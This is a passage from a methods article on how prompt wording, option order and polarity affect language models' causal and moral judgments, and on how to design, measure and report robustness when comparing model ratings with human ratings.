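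In the scenario comparison, the model also answered a different question under each prompt. It gave its own rating of how ethical an act was under the repeated prompt, but predicted how a sample of people would rate the act under the proportions prompt. Much of the improvement could come from asking about people at all. The family beliefs are a fairer test because the repeated prompt there already included an instruction to answer as one randomly selected participant, and the proportions prompt still did far better.

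A model that estimates proportions well may still be poor at imitating particular people. When Llama 3.3 70B was given the age, sex, education and other details of 16,000 real respondents, its answers correlated with theirs at only 0.28. Researchers also can't rely on a model's confidence to tell them which ratings to trust. GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings was unrelated to its error, and GPT-4o mini was slightly more confident when its ratings were further off. GPT-5 was much better at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing, with a correlation of 0.81.

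### Rankings, factor effects and levels

A claim that models agree with humans can be about the ranking of the stories, the effect of some factor in them, or the level of the ratings. A change of prompt affects these differently. In an invented example, a model judges whether Billy caused the break in two versions of a story, one in which he broke a rule and one in which he had permission. Prompt B lowers the log-odds of a "yes" by 2 compared with prompt A, and prompt C lowers them by 4.

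| | Billy broke a rule | Billy had permission | Effect of the rule | MoCa classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 70% yes | 45% yes | 25 points | yes, ambiguous |
| Prompt B | 24% yes | 10% yes | 14 points | no, no |
| Prompt C | 4% yes | 1% yes | 3 points | no, no |

The rule's effect has the same direction under every prompt, but in percentage points it shrinks almost to nothing when both versions are below 4%. The levels change completely, and so do the classes that MoCa would compare with people's. The difference in log-odds between the two versions stays at 1.05 throughout, so a researcher who can read the probabilities can still recover the rule's effect. A model that only prints "yes" or "no" would print "no" to both versions under prompt C in nearly every run.

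Rating levels are the least reliable in the real data too. On the new moral scenarios, GPT-5's and Qwen-3-32B's ratings both correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, but GPT-5's mean squared error was nearly twice as large (1.10 against 0.61). One prompt is far from enough to support a claim that a model blames people as harshly as humans do.

A model's ranking of stories changes less with the prompt when the stories differ widely. In Huang's ratings of moral acceptability, changing the form of the prompt shifted a model's stance by far less than the gap between strongly opposed and strongly supported cases, though neighbouring cases could swap places. But wide differences protect the ranking only if the prompt shifts the ratings of all the stories in roughly the same way. The prompt "James is a consequentialist." did not, and the model could no longer tell clear moral cases apart.

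Evidence on whether prompting changes how much story features affect judgments is mixed, and it includes the only direct evidence on causation. Nie and colleagues measured each feature's effect as the difference in the average rate of "yes" answers between stories with the feature and stories with its opposite. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to judge an abnormal event to be the cause than a normal one. In GPT-3.5, the size of this effect varied noticeably with the prompting method, including personas and the searched prompts. On the moral stories, prompting methods changed the effect of whether an act benefits the agent, but hardly changed the effect of whether the harm was inevitable.

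The direction of a factor's effect can also differ between models, whatever the prompt. People are more inclined to name a cause when someone breaks a rule than when something merely unusual happens. GPT-4 had a similar tendency, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT leaned strongly the other way. One prompt can be enough to detect a difference that large, but not to establish how strongly a model weighs a broken rule compared with how people do.

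## How to test and report robustness

One prompt cannot establish how closely a model's verdicts match people's, so researchers have to use several and decide which to include and what to report about the differences between them. Most of the methods for this come from work on surveys, moral dilemmas and benchmarks. They apply equally well to causation ratings, so the worked example here is about whether Billy caused the horse to break.

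### Choosing the forms before seeing the answers

A researcher who tries many forms and picks which to report can reach almost any conclusion. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, showed this by repeating a well-known study in which a language model filled in missing answers for American survey respondents. Cummins used 66 defensible combinations of model, temperature, prompt style and background information. In the 53 that gave enough usable answers, the correlation between patterns in the model's answers and patterns in people's answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original study's figure was 0.72.

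Cummins recommends writing down the study's purpose, the human data for comparison, the measure of success and the list of forms before collecting any data. The researcher should then publish a specification curve, a chart of the results from every combination. Crainic, Yee and Koh's *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* applies the same idea to 2,592 combinations across six models answering election-survey questions.

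Researchers who need a single best prompt, for example to predict human ratings of new stories, should choose it on one set of data and report its score on another. Cummins chose the best of 252 combinations using half of a group of 85 people. Its estimate of a correlation between two attitudes was off by 0.003 on that half and by 0.381 on the other. In the larger study, with 500 respondents, the chosen combination's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Cummins held out people, but a study of blame or causation should also hold out stories, because a prompt's agreement score depends heavily on the stories used.

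The forms should also cover every combination of the factors instead of changing one factor at a time. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-4 which of two sets of items was closer to a third. The model chose the first option 54% of the time when the options had letters and 73% of the time when they had symbols such as % and *. A test of option order that used only letters would have missed the larger effect with symbols.

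Crossing factors also shows whether a factor of interest affects answers more than an arbitrary one. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the question and the answer symbols. For many questions, the choice among equivalent versions explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did.

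### Twelve forms for one causal question

"Cause" has no natural opposite, but "true" does, so a researcher can reverse the causal question by changing one word.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Polarity | "Is it true that…" or "Is it false that…" |
| Option order | "Answer yes or no" or "Answer no or yes" |
| Statement | "Billy caused the horse to break", "the horse broke because of Billy" or "Billy was a cause of the horse breaking" |

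This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 forms. With five runs of each form, every story takes 60 calls to the model, so MoCa's 144 causal stories take 8,640. Each call should be a fresh conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next.

The three statements should mean the same thing. "Billy was responsible for the break" does not belong in the set because responsibility is a separate question, and "Billy was the cause" does not belong because it suggests that there was only one cause. Researchers who use a model to write paraphrases need to check them by hand. In *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), about 84% of the automatic paraphrases for the BIG-Bench Hard tasks passed this check.

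A model might misread an awkward question like "Is it false that Billy caused the horse to break?" A few control stories with obvious answers, such as one in which Billy is at home when the horse breaks, would reveal this. The researcher also needs a pass mark that doesn't depend on the models' results. In their Norwegian questionnaire study, Andersen and Dichas required models to pass the control questions at least as often as people did (92.2% of the time).

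People should answer the same 12 forms as the model. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) point out that researchers have largely assumed, without testing, that only models are sensitive to prompt changes. If "because of Billy" raises the share of "yes" answers by ten points in both people and the model, the model has responded to the wording as people do.

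Collecting 25 human answers for each form of each story would take 43,200 judgments. It would be cheaper to assign each participant one form at random and collect two answers per form for each story. That makes 24 answers per story, about as many as MoCa collected, and 3,456 in all. Two answers are too few to judge one form of one story reliably, but each form would have 288 answers across the stories, enough to detect an average shift of about ten points.

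The researcher should send the 8,640 calls in random order, so that a change in a hosted model from one day to the next does not affect some forms more than others. Himmelreich saw GPT-4o's answers to one trolley prompt change within nine days. He couldn't tell whether the server configuration had changed, because he had not recorded the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI returns with each reply to identify that configuration, and he advised recording it.

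The published report should give the exact model version, the dates, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the amount of reasoning the model actually used. Huang (2026) found in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning on 99.1% of calls at its low reasoning setting, so describing those answers as "with reasoning" would mislead readers.

### What to publish

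Before calculating anything, the researcher recodes the answers so that the same code always means the same verdict. For example, "no" to "Is it false that Billy caused the break?" counts as a verdict that Billy caused it. The results in this table are invented.

| What to publish | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | One score for each of the 12 forms, then the median and range | 49% (38% to 57%) |
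| Flip rate | Share of pairs of runs that disagree when the two runs use different forms | 14% |
| Noise floor | Share of pairs of runs that disagree when both use the same form | 5% |
| Answer-word pull | Contrast between "true" and "false" questions, averaged over both option orders | −0.12 |
| Position pull | Half the difference between that contrast with "yes" first and with "no" first | −0.05 |
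| Abstentions | Share of replies with no readable verdict, overall and for each form | 3% (0% to 11%) |

The flip rate and the noise floor should both come from pairs of runs, so that they are comparable. Suppose one form gives the verdict that Billy caused the break in four of five runs, and another form gives it in one of five. Within each form, four of the ten pairs of runs disagree, so the noise floor is 40%. Across the two forms, 17 of the 25 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 68%.

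The answer-word pull in this table still includes any verdict attachment. Separating the two requires lettered options like Huang's, which add 120 calls per story. A researcher could use them only for stories on which the model is close to a tie. Thirty such stories would add 3,600 calls.

Reports should list abstentions separately because leaving them out can create a false result. Most of GPT-4o's replies to Himmelreich's original trolley question contained no clear answer, and he argues that researchers should analyse such replies instead of excluding them. In Cummins's survey study, among the combinations that produced a correlation, the number of respondents with a complete set of answers from the model ranged from 6 to 500, and a high correlation based on six respondents is very weak evidence.

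Margins of error should reflect the number of stories, not the number of calls. Huang made 1.35 million calls but calculated his intervals by resampling the dilemmas, and no comparison had more than 18 of them. More calls measure the model's answers to those dilemmas more precisely, but they don't show how it would answer others.

### How many forms and how many runs

A small pilot can show whether to use model calls for more forms or more runs. Suppose a model rates how much each story's character caused the outcome, and the researcher rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Ratings vary for several reasons, and the researcher estimates a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) for each.

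- **Story (0.060).** The stories differ in how strongly the character seems to have caused the outcome.
- **Story by form (0.020).** A form raises the rating of some stories and lowers that of others. For example, "because of" might raise Billy's rating and lower that of the man who sets off the motion detector.
- **Run (0.010).** The same prompt gives different ratings on different runs.

(All three numbers are invented.) If the researcher averages the ratings over F forms with R runs of each, the reliability of a story's average is

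reliability = story / (story + story-by-form / F + run / (F × R))

Averaging over more forms shrinks the story-by-form variance, while the run variance shrinks with the total number of calls. With one call per story, the reliability is

0.060 / (0.060 + 0.020 + 0.010) = 0.67

With six forms and five runs of each, it is

0.060 / (0.060 + 0.020/6 + 0.010/30) = 0.94

Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability above 0.7, according to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). One call per story gives a reliability just below 0.7. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, uses a similar formula to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models.

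Reliability can be hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to calculate the smallest difference between two stories that the design can detect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks in which one model scores another, gives a formula for comparing two systems. Applied to two stories, it is

smallest difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error), where error = story-by-form / F + run / (F × R)

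| Design | Calls per story | Calls for 144 stories | Reliability | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 form, 1 run | 1 | 144 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 1 form, 30 runs | 30 | 4,320 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 6 forms, 5 runs | 30 | 4,320 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 12 forms, 1 run | 12 | 1,728 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 12 forms, 5 runs | 60 | 8,640 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Running one prompt 30 times barely helps, because repeated runs don't reduce the story-by-form variance. Twelve forms with one run each do better than six forms with five runs each, with less than half the calls. But *Ask Which, Not How Good*, which uses three runs, explains that one run per form cannot separate run variance from story-by-form variance. Such a design therefore has no noise floor. A sensible compromise is to run all 12 forms once on every story and five times on 30 of the stories, which takes 3,168 calls.

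The invented variances may be too high or too low for a real model. Huang calculated how well a single randomly chosen form preserves the order of his dilemmas and got values from 0.79 to 0.97 across models. His dilemmas ranged from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable acts, which makes the order easy to preserve. He measured acceptability, and none of the studies here reports these variances for causation.

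Researchers also can't rely on variance estimates from other tasks. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that the prompt explained 36% of the variation in the originality of models' ideas but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, therefore recommends a small pilot that varies the same factors as the full study. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts he tried. But across Himmelreich's trolley prompts, one model's share of "yes" answers ranged from 14% to 100%.

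### Shifts that reliability misses

The formula leaves out any effect that a form has on all stories equally. If one form lowers every rating by 0.2, Billy's rating falls from 0.7 to 0.5, but the order of the stories stays the same. A reliability of 0.94 therefore means that another set of similar forms would rank the stories in nearly the same order, though the ratings themselves could differ.

A stricter version of the formula measures this by adding the variance between the forms' averages, divided by the number of forms. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which treats its prompts as a sample from a larger set, calculates both versions and calls them relative and absolute reliability. If the variance between forms is 0.030 (also invented), the absolute reliability is 0.50 with one call per story and 0.87 with six forms and five runs. A researcher needs the absolute figure to say that Billy's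 rating is 0.7, but only the relative one to say that it is higher than another character's. With six forms, the variance between forms is estimated from only six averages, so the estimate is rough.

Neither version detects a shift that every form shares. A model that rates everyone 0.2 higher than people do, whatever the prompt, can have a reliability close to 1. So can a model that consistently ranks the stories by an irrelevant feature, such as length. Only a comparison with human ratings reveals these problems, so the researcher should also publish the average signed difference between the model's ratings and people's.

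### Average, best prompt or full range

One way to summarise a model's answers to several forms of a question is to average them. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. They combined three question templates with two orders of the actions to make six forms, and took the average over these forms as the model's probability of choosing an action.

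The average depends on how much weight each template gets. Suppose a model says "yes" 80% of the time with one template, 40% with another and 30% with a third. Equal weights give 50%, which MoCa would class as ambiguous. If the researcher thinks the first template is closer to how people really ask, gives it two thirds of the weight and splits the rest equally, the average is 65%, which is a "yes". Scherrer and colleagues used equal weights and state that the analyst is responsible for choosing the weights.

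They also published a consistency score, which is 1 minus the average divergence between each form's answers and the overall average. A model that chooses an action half the time under every form scores 1. A model that chooses it 90% of the time under three forms and 10% of the time under the other three has the same average, but its consistency is about 0.47 (with the divergence in bits). From the average alone, a model with no preference would look the same as one whose preference depends on the prompt.

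Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary of results across prompts depends on its purpose. A model developer may want to know how well a model performs across all prompts, while a product builder can choose the best prompt and needs only that score. The team tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with an average of more than 175 paraphrases per task. On BIG-Bench Hard's causal task, 11 models ranked in a fairly similar order across paraphrases (Kendall's W of 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings). This was the second most stable of the 15 tasks from that benchmark. But those models are now old, and models can rank the same under two prompts even when many of their verdicts differ.

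For a comparison with people, the median and range over all forms are a better summary than the best prompt's score. Brucks and Toubia propose taking the majority answer over a crossed set of prompts. They used 32 prompts for each comparison between two randomly generated sets, and with some prompts the model always chose the same set. The majority answer chose that set 50.01% of the time for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1, close to the 50% expected from an unbiased judge.

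That result shows that balancing removes the biases, but not that the remaining answers are right. Brucks and Toubia point out that a coin toss is also unbiased. In a further experiment with single words, they compared the majority answers with a rough independent measure of similarity and found that accuracy had improved. The only such measure of whether Billy caused the break is people's answers.

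Himmelreich asks for several prompts and repeated testing over time as a minimum standard for claims about models' moral reasoning. Testing combinations of prompt changes matters too. Each of his variants changed one feature of the original prompt, so his results cannot show how the changes combine.

### Does the average mean anything?

A model's average answer over arbitrary prompts may not be its real view. If a model answers "no" to every question, its average looks evenly balanced, so MoCa would class it as ambiguous on all 144 causal stories. It would then match people on the 46 stories that are ambiguous for them, even though its answers don't depend on the stories. Its answer-word pull would reveal this, because it would be as large as possible.

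Averaging over polarity and option order is easy to justify, because a model's preference for the last option or the word "no" does not reflect a judgment about Billy. The case for averaging over paraphrases or scales is weaker. In Cummins's smaller study, the estimated correlation between two attitudes ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across combinations, and the average of 0.21 was close to the human value of 0.26. The match could be luck, and a researcher without the human data couldn't check it. It is safer to average over polarity and order, and to show the results for each paraphrase separately.

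Some prompt variants may also change the question. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) describes how changing a prompt can alter what a model infers about unstated facts. For example, "The horse broke because of Billy" might suggest that he did something rough, though the story mentions only his weight. Messing accepts only variants that keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring the same. By that rule, yes/no questions and 0-to-10 ratings belong in separate analyses, and so do verdicts given before and after an explanation.

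When it is unclear whether two paraphrases ask the same question, human answers to both can help to decide. If people's answers clearly differ, the researcher should treat the paraphrases as two questions. If people answer both alike and the model does not, the difference counts as a failure of robustness. This test works only if the participants understood both questions, which the researcher can check with the control stories.

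Large designs can be expensive, but a smaller one can provide much of the benefit. In a safety benchmark where models judged other models' replies, Messing estimated that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% and take nine times as many judge calls. Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5% and take 120 times as many calls as one prompt and one judge.

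Cummins argues that if researchers need human data to find out which prompts work, they may do better to put that effort into collecting the human answers they wanted in the first place. This is a strong argument against using models as cheap substitutes for participants. It doesn't apply to researchers who want to know whether models judge causes as people do, since they need both sets of answers anyway.

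### The least a small study should do

Brucks and Toubia recommend balancing at least option order and labels. For a yes/no question about causation, a small study can do this with four forms, combining two polarities of one statement with two option orders. Running each form three times on 50 stories takes 600 calls and, with the invented variances above, would give a reliability of 0.91. The researcher should add a few control stories, send all the calls in random order, save every reply and publish the agreement score for each form alongside the noise floor.

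Researchers who can collect more ratings should add paraphrases before adding runs, because a study with one statement supports claims only about that statement. More stories also help, because with 50 stories, an agreement score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. A study of that size could not reliably distinguish a model that agrees with people on 45% of stories from one that agrees on 55%.
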